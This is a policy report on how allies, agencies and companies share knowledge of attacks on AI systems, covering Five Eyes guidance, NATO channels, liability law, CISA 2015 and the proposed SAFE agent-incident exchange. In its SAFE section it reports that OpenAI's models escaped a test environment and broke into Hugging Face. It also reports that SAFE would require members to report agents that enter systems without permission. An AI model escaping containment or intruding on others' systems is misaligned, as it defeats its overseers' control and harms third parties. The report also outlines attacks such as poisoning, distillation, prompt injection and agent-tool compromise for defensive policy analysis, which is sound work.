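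Agencies could close some of these gaps without creating a new body. CISA could add fields for an attack's success rate and test conditions to its checklist, and the AI Security Center could accept the same checklist. Agencies would still have to decide whether to send a completed checklist, particularly when the attack might also work on an enemy's model.

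## How do allied countries share these methods?

An attack that works on one country's drone may also work on its allies' drones, particularly if they bought the same model. Warning the allies helps them prepare, but each additional government that learns the method could leak it. Allies therefore mostly give general advice to everyone and share data, software and test results only within small groups.

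The best-known small group is the Five Eyes, made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have agreements to share intelligence, and their cyber agencies also publish joint advice on AI security.

### Joint advice from the Five Eyes

Agencies from all five countries signed the NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a guide for organisations that run AI models built by somebody else. It is labelled TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may read and share it.

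Several of its measures correspond to published attacks. The agencies advise owners to return only the data a user needs, which makes model inversion harder. (Kegelmeyer's "enemy tank" example illustrates the same point.) They also advise owners to watch for rapid or repetitive queries, which may come from someone probing the model, and to inspect downloaded models in an isolated environment before using them. The scanners they mention look for malicious code, and TrojAI's results suggest that a backdoor in a model's parameters would be harder to find.

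This advice is easy to share among five governments because an opponent who reads it learns very little about which attacks the agencies have seen. But an engineer who already follows the research will not learn much from it.

The same agencies, except Canada's, signed the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which deals mainly with poisoning and the supply of training data. They recommend logging every change to a dataset in a record that users can add to but not alter, with each change digitally signed by whoever made it. They also recommend that buyers ask suppliers to certify that their data and models contain no known compromised data.

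These measures work best against someone who tampers with data after an organisation has collected it. A signature proves that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not that the file was clean at that point. The harmless decoy programs in Lohn's antivirus example could all carry valid signatures. The agencies also advise checking data before accepting it. That is the right stage to look for this attack, but a check for malicious files would not flag the decoys, because they are harmless.

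The most detailed joint guide came from Australia. On 30 April 2026, the agencies of all five countries released the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which describes several fictional attacks. In one, an organisation lets an AI agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to its email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to gain the agent's powers. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

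Defenders can use this story to see which permissions to remove. It describes a tactic and a technique but almost no procedure, because the agencies do not explain how the attacker compromises the tool.

The agencies warn that existing lists, including ATLAS, focus on weaknesses in language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. This slightly understates ATLAS's coverage, since MITRE had already added agent techniques by then, but new agent attacks may well appear faster than anyone can catalogue them. The agencies want governments and AI developers to compile threat information together, agree on common categories and share their test results. They suggest CISA's playbook as a model.

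They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but acknowledge that agents already support critical defence missions. Five weeks later, the US President told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. An allied officer could draw opposite conclusions from the two documents about how far the Americans trust their agents.

Later in 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published joint guidance on attacks that use up an organisation's paid allowance of AI processing. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* explains that the attacker may want to lock out legitimate users or run up the bill. One method is to send queries that make a model process its own output repeatedly. A sudden jump in use can also be a sign that someone is stealing data.

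### What the public guides leave out

The public guides from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies contain little that is specific to any one attacker. In a joint statement in June 2026, the heads of the agencies called their partnership "deep and transparent", which may be true of what they exchange in private.

In September 2026, the NSA, FBI and CISA published a detailed advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns against American models. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that they said had copied abilities from these models since at least late 2024. The agencies listed signs that a model is under attack and matched the attackers' methods to ATLAS techniques. One method is to send queries through resellers, known as "transfer stations", to hide where the queries come from.

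The American advisory lists no ally as an author, probably because the victims were American companies. Diplomacy may be another reason, since each co-signing government would have had to agree to accuse six Chinese companies of distillation and say that their government probably knew. If so, joint documents will tend to be vaguer than national ones. Allies can still read the advisory, but so can the accused companies, which now know, for instance, that US agencies advise developers to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation.

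### Military channels

Armed forces also have other channels. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a study for CSET, surveys those available to the US Department of Defense. The memberships below are as of 2021.

| Channel | Members | What they share | Relevance to attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | 30 countries | Standards, exercises and policy | Could set a required level of robustness |
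| The Technical Cooperation Program | The Five Eyes | Research, software and trials | Includes research on trustworthy AI |
| Test and evaluation agreements | The US with 11 countries separately, and a joint programme for the Five Eyes | Test sites, tools and staff | Could cover joint tests of attacks and defences |
| AI Partnership for Defense | 16 countries | Views on AI policy and adoption | Mostly responsible use rather than attack methods |

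NATO's Science and Technology Organization has led much of the alliance's technical work on unmanned systems. At a maritime exercise in September 2019, 800 people tested whether dozens of unmanned systems from different countries could work together. Stanley-Lockman suggests that data from such exercises could help allies test AI, but says it is a separate question whether anyone stored the data in a usable form.

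NATO has the largest military standards office, which could help allies compare their test results. Stanley-Lockman proposes that NATO set "the level of robustness required for a given operation", which has no civilian equivalent, and require developers to document details such as the lighting in their training images. If allies documented these details in the same way, a Dutch engineer could tell whether a Norwegian test result applied to a Dutch detector. But she notes that member countries find it harder to implement standards than to agree on them.

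Some of what NATO-linked bodies publish on AML is for commanders rather than engineers. Alhajjar, a West Point mathematician, warns in his essay that an autonomous weapon could mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, and that software could label a bomb as a rock. He explains transfer and recommends adversarial training and human supervision, but reports no new attack and no test results. An essay like this can persuade a commander to ask whether anyone has tested a new system against attack, but it can't help the engineer who has to run the test.

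The Technical Cooperation Program, or TTCP, lets the Five Eyes work on the same software. In November 2018 Australia hosted its Autonomous Warrior exercise, which included a trial of Allied Impact, a shared control system. The system combined parts from every Five Eyes country except New Zealand and was meant to let one person control 17 unmanned vehicles. More than 100 engineers worked on it.

The trial shows how closely these countries can cooperate, although it was about control rather than AML. It also shows why they need to tell one another about weaknesses. If Canada supplies one part of a shared system and somebody learns to deceive that part, the operator may send a British or Australian vehicle to the wrong place. The TTCP later began a three-year project on AI, covering trustworthiness, international law and the move from research to use. The Five Eyes have also shared data for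 Project Maven, an American programme that uses machine learning to analyse surveillance imagery.

**Test and evaluation agreements** let one country use another's test sites and pay per use, so the partners do not have to build a joint site or agree on a shared budget. The partners can also send staff to work at each other's sites. Stanley-Lockman argues that AI systems need tests against adversarial attack, and that both countries have more reason to trust a system that performs well in an unfamiliar foreign setting. This is probably the most useful of the four channels for AML, because the results of attacks depend heavily on local conditions. Even without an attack, a detector trained and tested only in the Arizona desert might fail in a Norwegian winter.

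Smaller groups of allies can make their own agreements. Carter reports in *UK, US, and Canada Collab on AI and Cyber Research for Defence* that the three countries agreed to research and test AI and cyber technologies together so that new capabilities can reach operational use sooner.

**The AI Partnership for Defense** is the least formal of the channels in the table. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center created it as a forum for like-minded countries, without negotiating a treaty. Its members included Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Israel, which belong to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes. Stanley-Lockman considers countries in Asia and the Pacific under-represented in the older agreements, so the partnership filled a gap. But its informality makes it better suited to discussing policy than to sharing working attacks.

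### Britain's laboratory and other non-American efforts

The United Kingdom announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO cyber defence conference in London. Its partners include GCHQ, the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the AI Safety Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and Queen's University Belfast (Wood, 2024, *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security*).

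The British programme brings together intelligence staff, defence scientists and academics, whereas the comparable American work is divided among the NSA, DARPA, IARPA and others. A British academic with a new attack may therefore find it easier to reach someone who knows whether it matters. The government's initial funding was a modest £8.2 million, roughly equal to the $10 million that the Pentagon requested for a single year of GARD, although ministers invited companies to add to it.

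Pat McFadden, the minister who announced LASR, said it would help Britain and its allies stay ahead of their adversaries. But every partner on Wood's list is British, so allies would have to receive the laboratory's findings through another channel. Wood also found the announcement vague about which threats the laboratory would study, and thought its work overlapped with that of the AI Safety Institute. The laboratory's partners and budget do not show whether it has produced results.

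Three agreements connect Britain, Canada and Australia without the United States:

- **Britain and Australia** agreed in May 2026 to work together on AI security. The UK technology department, DSIT (2026), says that Britain's AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) also shares good practice through an international network on measuring and evaluating AI.
- **Australia and Canada** agreed to exchange information on AI risks, methods, tools and evaluations, and to do joint research, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Their AI safety institutes were to carry this out, although Australia had yet to set one up at the time.
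- **Britain and Canada** renewed an earlier partnership in autumn 2026. The government statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* promises regular exchanges on new risks and ways of testing for them. The two countries will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

Civilian institutes lead much of this work, so it is more likely to cover jailbreaks and prompt injection than ways to hide a vehicle from a drone. The British-Canadian agreement still depends partly on the older alliance, because the two governments plan to use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" rather than build new ones.

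### How one attack might reach an ally

Suppose an American defence laboratory has a printed pattern that makes an image classifier miss vehicles, and a British laboratory wants to test its own classifier against it. The American file contains a description of the attack, the software that designs the pattern, images from a US drone and a table of success rates. The two laboratories would have to settle four matters:

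1. **Markings.** The American authors mark each part with the countries whose officials may read it. They might open the description to all NATO members, the software to the Five Eyes, and the drone images to Americans only.
2. **Disclosure.** If the British need a part that the markings withhold, American officials have to decide whether to release it. They would weigh Britain's need against the harm if the material leaked. They could also offer something less revealing, such as images from an older sensor.
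3. **Export.** The exclusion for fundamental research may cover software that a university has published, but unpublished details of a military sensor may need a licence, unless an exemption applies.
4. **Reuse.** The two sides need to agree what the British may do with the file. They will probably want to retrain their classifier on it, and perhaps show it to the contractor who maintains the system. The Americans may object to the contractor, or to British officials passing the file to a third country.

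The British could therefore receive only part of the file. With the description and the software but no drone images, they could design a pattern of their own, but they would not know whether a poor result meant that their classifier was robust or that they had made the pattern badly. They could tell from the success rates, which the Americans would be most reluctant to release.

Governments also coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. According to a Canadian government summary released through the Foreign Interference Commission (2024), its 42 member states include the Five Eyes and Russia. Membership therefore does not show that a country can be trusted with an attack method.

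The laboratories might avoid some of these difficulties by running tests for each other instead of exchanging files. The British could send a sealed copy of their classifier to an American test site, much as the TrojAI teams sent their detectors to NIST. Staff there would attack it and report how often it failed, and the drone images would stay in the United States.

This has drawbacks too. The Americans would hold a copy of a British model, and the British would get a failure rate without seeing the examples they need for retraining. The Americans might also be unable to release the report. In their 2025 data guide, the agencies advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. Under that rule, results from Secret images would be Secret, even if the British need only one number.

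### Obstacles between friends

Trust can be weak even within the Five Eyes. In September 2026, citing unnamed sources, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which the institute said no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By mid-October, after weeks of talks with Washington and the companies, a British minister said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

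Britain thus regained access to at least some models, but the delay matters for AML because the institute tests safeguards before release, so that developers can block the jailbreaks it finds before the public can use them. The Commerce Department's June order on two Anthropic models had gone further, since no exception for citizens of allied countries appears in the public accounts. An intelligence agreement evidently does not guarantee access to a private company's model.

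Allies' laws and doctrine also differ. Stanley-Lockman warns that if allies build AI on different legal and policy assumptions, they may field systems that their partners cannot use. These differences can also make it harder for allies to warn each other about attacks. If one country treats an attack on a detector as ordinary security information and another treats it as a weapon, the second country's engineers could be unable to answer the first country's questions.

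Test data is probably the hardest thing to share, because images from a military sensor reveal what the sensor can see. The NSA and its partners describe some partial solutions. In federated learning, each country would keep its own images, train a model on them, and send only the resulting changes to a central model, which combines them. Another method, differential privacy, adds a measured amount of noise, which makes it harder to work out whether a particular image was in the training data.

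The agencies warn that these methods can take a lot of computing power and the noise can make a model less accurate. Federated learning also makes each country depend on its partners' security. If an enemy poisons one country's images, the damage can spread to the model that every partner uses, and the other partners cannot inspect those images to find the cause.

Allies also differ in what they can do with a warning. Stanley-Lockman found that most were spending far less than the United States on military computing and the gap in capability was growing. A small air force may have nobody who can reproduce an attack or retrain a detector, so it would need a ready-made defence rather than a description of the attack.

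Lending staff to one another can help allied countries share these methods. A Dutch officer worked in the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and a British one in the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. But countries with few AI specialists are reluctant to lend them, and the American exchange programmes for military engineers and scientists are not meant for transferring technical data. A visiting engineer may come home with a better idea of which questions to ask, but without that data.

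### Small groups or wide ones

The main argument for sharing in small groups is that a leak is less likely. If each government had, hypothetically, a 1 per cent chance of leaking a method in a given year, independently of the others, a group of five would have about a 5 per cent chance of a leak and a group of 30 about 26 per cent. A small group can also decide faster. Stanley-Lockman points out that NATO's members find it hard to reach consensus and often cooperate in smaller groups outside the alliance's framework. The Five Eyes also have existing intelligence agreements, which TTCP can use to exchange sensitive data.

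Allies fight in larger groups than the ones in which they share these methods. If the United States keeps an attack secret from Poland, and that attack causes a Polish detector to miss a column of vehicles, the error may enter a common picture of the battlefield. American commanders may then act on it, and the United States would have gained nothing from its secrecy. Stanley-Lockman makes the related political point that leaders who doubt their information may disagree and lose time.

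Wide groups can also save effort. Thirty countries would need 435 agreements if each pair negotiated separately, whereas one NATO standard could cover them all. Wide groups also offer more varied test conditions. Testing an attack in Norwegian snow, Greek sunlight and Baltic fog shows more about its limits than three trials on the same American range, and the Indo-Pacific countries in the AI Partnership for Defense would add more types of terrain.

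The right size of group therefore depends on what is being shared. A general description of a printed pattern can go to 30 countries at little risk, since researchers have already published several such patterns. The success rate of an attack against a named drone should go only to countries that fly the drone or will depend on its data, whichever alliance they belong to. That could mean telling Poland but not New Zealand, and existing groups are poorly set up for this. An agency used to sharing with the Five Eyes would have to work out which countries are exposed to each attack, which requires knowing what equipment its allies operate.

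## Why do companies and researchers hold back what they know?

Most of the channels described so far depend on people choosing to report attacks. In July 2022, CSET and a technology policy programme at Stanford University held a workshop on, among other things, what stops them. Security and red-team staff from companies attended, along with lawyers, government officials and academics who study AML. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conclusions. Its 17 authors include Lohn, Liaghati of MITRE, staff of Microsoft, NVIDIA and DeepMind, and a chief of test and evaluation at the Pentagon's AI office.

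Some companies don't report attacks because they haven't noticed them. Spotting an attack on a model can take machine-learning expertise that many security teams lack. There was also no standard way to track models, datasets and their weaknesses, so nobody could tell how many systems shared a given flaw. Most of what people knew about AI vulnerabilities came from academic research, security companies and internal red teams.

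Organisations that saw an attack rarely told competitors, suppliers, users or the government. Participants from industry and government said that regular exchanges would help, but that "bureaucratic, policy, and cultural barriers" hindered them. They also lacked a trusted forum where they could share incidents with some protection. The workshop could not measure how much each barrier mattered. It took place four months before the release of ChatGPT, so its conclusions predate most of the concern about prompt injection.

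Musser and colleagues list eleven recommendations. Some concern habits, such as thinking about security from the start of a project, and outsiders cannot easily check whether companies have changed them. Others are easier to follow up:

| Recommendation | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Extend existing security processes to AI | CISA's 2025 playbook asks for details of the model and the ATLAS techniques used, but not for an attack's success rate |
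| Set up ways to share information about attacks | MITRE opened AI Incident Sharing and the NSA set up its threats exchange; how much either receives is unclear |
| Explain how AI fits existing security rules, and set minimum standards | Congress has ordered security standards for AI that the Department of Defense buys; progress is unclear |
| Leave anti-hacking law alone for now | Congress seems to have done so |
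| Fund open-source security tools | DARPA's GARD programme, which began before the workshop, released several and then ended |
| Provide test sites or audits | CAISI tests advanced models, and DARPA has planned field exercises under SABER |

Governments and companies have therefore built several of the missing channels. Whether people use them depends on what they risk by reporting and what they get in return.

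### What a company risks by reporting

A company that admits somebody fooled its model may lose customers to a rival that kept quiet about the same problem. It may also attract the government's attention. In June 2026, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models within days after Amazon found a jailbreak. After that, a company could reasonably fear losing a product as well as its reputation.

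**Liability** is harder to judge because little of the law is settled. Musser and colleagues explain that no general American statute requires most companies to secure their systems, and that courts have decided almost no cybersecurity cases on their merits. Sellers disclaim responsibility in their contracts, and victims struggle to show the kind of harm needed to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has brought many cases over poorly secured customer data, though its authority to do so is disputed. If a company claims that its model is robust but the model has foreseeable weaknesses, the FTC might also treat that claim as deceptive.

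Reporting a weakness could make it easier to prove that it was foreseeable. Suppose the maker of a vehicle detector warns its rivals that a printed pattern defeats it, but continues to advertise it as reliable. If the detector later fails and somebody is hurt, the victim's lawyer would want that warning as evidence. A maker that never tested for the pattern would have no such document. Fear of liability can therefore discourage companies from even looking for weaknesses.

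**Contracts** can forbid disclosures that the law would allow. A contractor that finds a flaw in an air force's detector may need the air force's permission to discuss it. A company that builds its product on another firm's model may have agreed to keep its test results confidential.

**Trade secrets** lose their legal protection if their owners do not take reasonable care to keep them secret. A useful report on an attack may include the model's architecture and details of its training data, both of which CISA requests in its playbook. RAND's results suggest that training data is also worth hiding from attackers, so companies have a security reason as well as a commercial one to leave it out.

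**Antitrust law**, which restricts agreements between competitors, adds another risk. An article in Lawfare argues that even a perceived chance of enforcement can deter cautious companies from cooperating on safety. The risk depends largely on what companies do with the information they share. Three developers that warn one another about a jailbreak have only exchanged facts, but if they also agree to release no new models until all have fixed it, customers have to wait, and a regulator might object even though the motive was safety.

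### Computer-misuse law and outside testers

Researchers who test other people's systems face a different law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Act prohibits getting information from a computer without authorisation, or damaging one by knowingly sending it code or commands. Musser and colleagues point out that many attacks on AI do not require unauthorised access, so it is unclear which of them the law covers.

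Someone who puts a printed pattern on their own car has not accessed anyone's computer. A researcher who copies a chatbot by recording its answers may be using an ordinary account, although the owner's terms of use probably forbid the copying. Poisoning is more likely to be illegal, because the law defines damage to include any impairment to the integrity of data or a system. Prompt injection could be legal or illegal, depending on what the model does as a result.

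The workshop's participants still advised against a new law on "AI hacking". They thought existing laws probably covered malicious attacks and a new one could easily catch harmless conduct. But uncertainty about the law deters honest testers more than criminals. The Justice Department told federal prosecutors in May 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue a tester or close the tester's account. Companies can remove much of this risk by publishing a disclosure programme that invites outsiders to test their products.

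### Why it pays to receive reports and send none

Even without legal risks, a company has a reason to keep quiet, because it would have to pay for writing a report that benefits others. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Suppose ten companies belong to an exchange, and each discovers one new attack a year. Writing up an attack and having lawyers check the report costs the sender $50,000. Each report saves every company that receives it $20,000.

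| What the other nine companies do | This company sends its report | This company keeps its report |
|---|---|---|
| All send theirs | Gains $130,000 | Gains $180,000 |
| None send theirs | Loses $50,000 | Gains nothing |

Sending a report costs a company $50,000 and saves the other nine $180,000 between them, so the group gains from every report sent. But each company is $50,000 better off keeping its own report, whatever the others do. If all ten keep their reports, each gains nothing, whereas each would have gained $130,000 if all had sent them.

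Legal protection can lower the cost of reporting but gives the sender no benefit. If it cut the cost to $20,000, a company would still be better off staying silent, though by less. The exchange could instead send reports only to members that contribute. In the example, a company would then choose between gaining $130,000 and gaining nothing. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing partly works this way, because MITRE considers organisations for membership after they submit a report.

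Such a rule is hard to enforce, however, because an organiser cannot easily tell a company that found no attacks from one that hid them, and a company could qualify by sending something trivial. The example also leaves out competition, which gives companies less reason to share if a warning helps a rival win customers. But companies that deal with one another for years may share now because they expect help later.

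### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress tried to reduce the legal risks in 2015, with a law that lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with one another and with the government. (Lawyers call it CISA 2015, although it is separate from the agency of that name.) Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists its main protections:

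- Companies that share such information with one another are exempt from antitrust liability for doing so.
- They are protected from some lawsuits, including over monitoring their own systems for security purposes.
- The public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom of information laws.
- Sharing information does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.
- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

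These protections address several of the fears described above, but not all. The Act leaves existing contracts in force, so a contractor may still need its customer's permission to share information. It also protects the sharing of information, not the product, so a person hurt by a faulty detector could still sue its maker. Customers may still think less of a company, which no statute can prevent.

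It is less clear whether the Act covers attacks on models. An indicator can describe a security vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. That probably includes a prompt injection that exposes protected files, as with CISA's definition of a vulnerability. It is less likely to include a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon, because the safeguard it defeats protects the public rather than the computer. The Act's definition of a threat also excludes actions that only breach consumer terms of service.

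The printed pattern is the hardest case because a cybersecurity threat has to involve an action "on or through an information system", and someone who paints a vehicle may never touch such a system. A lawyer could argue that the pattern acts through the detector's camera, but a cautious company might not want to rely on that argument.

Congress has not resolved these doubts. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* notes that the February 2026 extension left the definitions unchanged. Lawyers writing for Mondaq advise companies that are unsure whether the Act covers them to look for other protection, such as the contract terms of the scheme they are joining.

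The Act's own future is uncertain too. It originally ran for ten years, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods:

1. The Act expired on 30 September 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down.
2. On 12 November Congress restored it until 30 January 2026.
3. After a second gap, President Trump signed another renewal on 3 February. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that it applied retroactively from the original expiry date and lasted until 30 September.
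4. A law approved on 2 September extended the Act to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

The cyber information-sharing Act was still in force on 23 November 2026 and due to expire on 11 December, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In July, however, a Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants the Act to address free speech, as the main obstacle to a long renewal. Industry groups warn that another lapse would also endanger Gold Eagle.

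Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the first lapse appears to have had a limited effect on sharing. Companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to renew the Act, or because the protections matter less to them than their lawyers say. A long lapse with no sign of renewal could have a larger effect.

### How the government's automated exchange has fared

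The Department of Homeland Security built a system called Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) to carry out the 2015 Act. Companies' and agencies' computers use it to exchange warning signs such as attackers' internet addresses. The department's inspector general, its independent auditor, has reviewed the system several times.

DHS OIG (2022), the inspector general's report on 2019 and 2020, recorded increases of more than 15 per cent among federal participants and 13 per cent among others, but found limited progress on the quality of the information. The number of participants then fell by 56 per cent, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to inspector general's figures quoted by The Record. The number of indicators shared fell by 93 per cent over the same period.

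Much of that fall happened because one important federal agency stopped sharing, citing security concerns. The inspector general also blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. Legal risk is an unlikely explanation, since the 2015 Act was in force throughout.

The volume later recovered, from about 1 million indicators in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2024. But one private participant supplied 89 per cent of the public collection and 83 per cent of the federal one, according to HSToday's *OIG*. If the total was 10 million, everyone else supplied between 1.1 and 1.7 million, not much more than the total for 2023. The number of users had fallen by 65 per cent since its peak in 2020.

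The free-rider problem would produce roughly this pattern, with one large contributor and many members that mostly receive. But the inspector general did not test that explanation, and companies may have left because they found the information unhelpful. A Mondaq account of a separate review reports that AIS sends everyone a single feed. Some agencies also kept their indicators within the government, or could not move them from classified systems to unclassified ones.

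An exchange for reports of attacks on AI could be even more fragile than Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). A few participants accounted for most of the volume in AIS, even though sharing an internet address takes almost no effort. Reporting a poisoned model takes more work, because an engineer has to investigate the model and a lawyer has to check the report.

### A proposed exchange for AI agents

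In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for incidents involving AI agents. The alliance had formed the previous month, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

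Under the draft, members would report an AI system that enters somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised. They would also have to keep evidence, including the prompts, the agent's use of tools and the permissions it had. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the deadlines:

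- **72 hours** to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data
- **Four business days** to send SAFE a confidential first report
- **30 days** to publish a preliminary account, where security and the law allow
- **90 days** to report on repairs

SAFE would cover only part of AML. Members would have to report a prompt injection that made an agent break into a supplier's network, but not a pattern that hid a vehicle from a drone.

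Members would also report certain near misses, which could be the most useful part of the scheme. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page and tries to open the payroll files, but lacks permission. The company has lost nothing and has no software flaw to patch, yet another company that gave the same agent wider access would want to know. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes this argument in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, and adds that nobody publishes such failures at present.

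The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises independent governance, so that no single company or industry controls the findings. SAFE would look for failures that recur across members and might publish tests and detection rules. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". A defence agency could therefore learn from SAFE but would still need another channel for classified information.

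SAFE's backers compare it to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation safety. Pilots have a reason to use that system, because the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. But SAFE offers no formal safe harbour, or legal protection for those who report. Its backers expect companies to take part anyway, because security teams are used to sharing threat information. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been "very little pushback".

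There are reasons to doubt this. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the incidents that prompted the proposal, had not joined the alliance, and neither had Google. In Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, accepted that some companies would ask whether sharing was in their interest, but pointed to the number of members and the hundreds of companies waiting to join. Those numbers are weak evidence that companies will share, since a company can join to receive reports and send none.

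Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports that the foundation took over the alliance from Nvidia about a month after it formed, which may reassure Nvidia's competitors. In early September SAFE was still a draft open for comment, and it is unclear whether it has received any reports since. ETV Bharat (2026) reports in Hindi that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile planning their own body to set standards for advanced models.

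Congress could provide some of the protection that SAFE lacks. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed board within CISA that would investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. Nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. But the board would investigate only selected cases, so learning about most near misses would still depend on voluntary reports.

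A legal duty to report would deal with free riders more directly. Under a rule due in early 2027, companies in 16 sectors, including defence suppliers, will have to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). An agent's failed attempt to open the payroll files would be far too minor to count.

### Safe harbours for outside testers

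SAFE mainly concerns companies' own accidents. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) addresses people who find weaknesses in somebody else's model. They lack legal protection and have no reliable way to get a finding to everyone it affects. The paper proposes legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a central body to pass reports to the right people.

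Outside testers often want to publish their findings because publication can help their careers, whereas a company usually gains little from publicising its own failures. The Stanford proposal also includes bounties for people who report flaws. In the invented example above, a bounty of more than $50,000 would make sending a report profitable, but someone would have to fund it.

A safe harbour also has limits. Each developer can give permission only for its own systems, but an attack may transfer to many others. A researcher who finds a jailbreak in one chatbot, with its maker's consent, may need consent from other companies before testing theirs for the same weakness. If one refuses, its customers may be the last to find out about the weakness. No developer can excuse a researcher from classification or export rules, so a safe harbour would do little for somebody who finds a weakness in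 a military detector.
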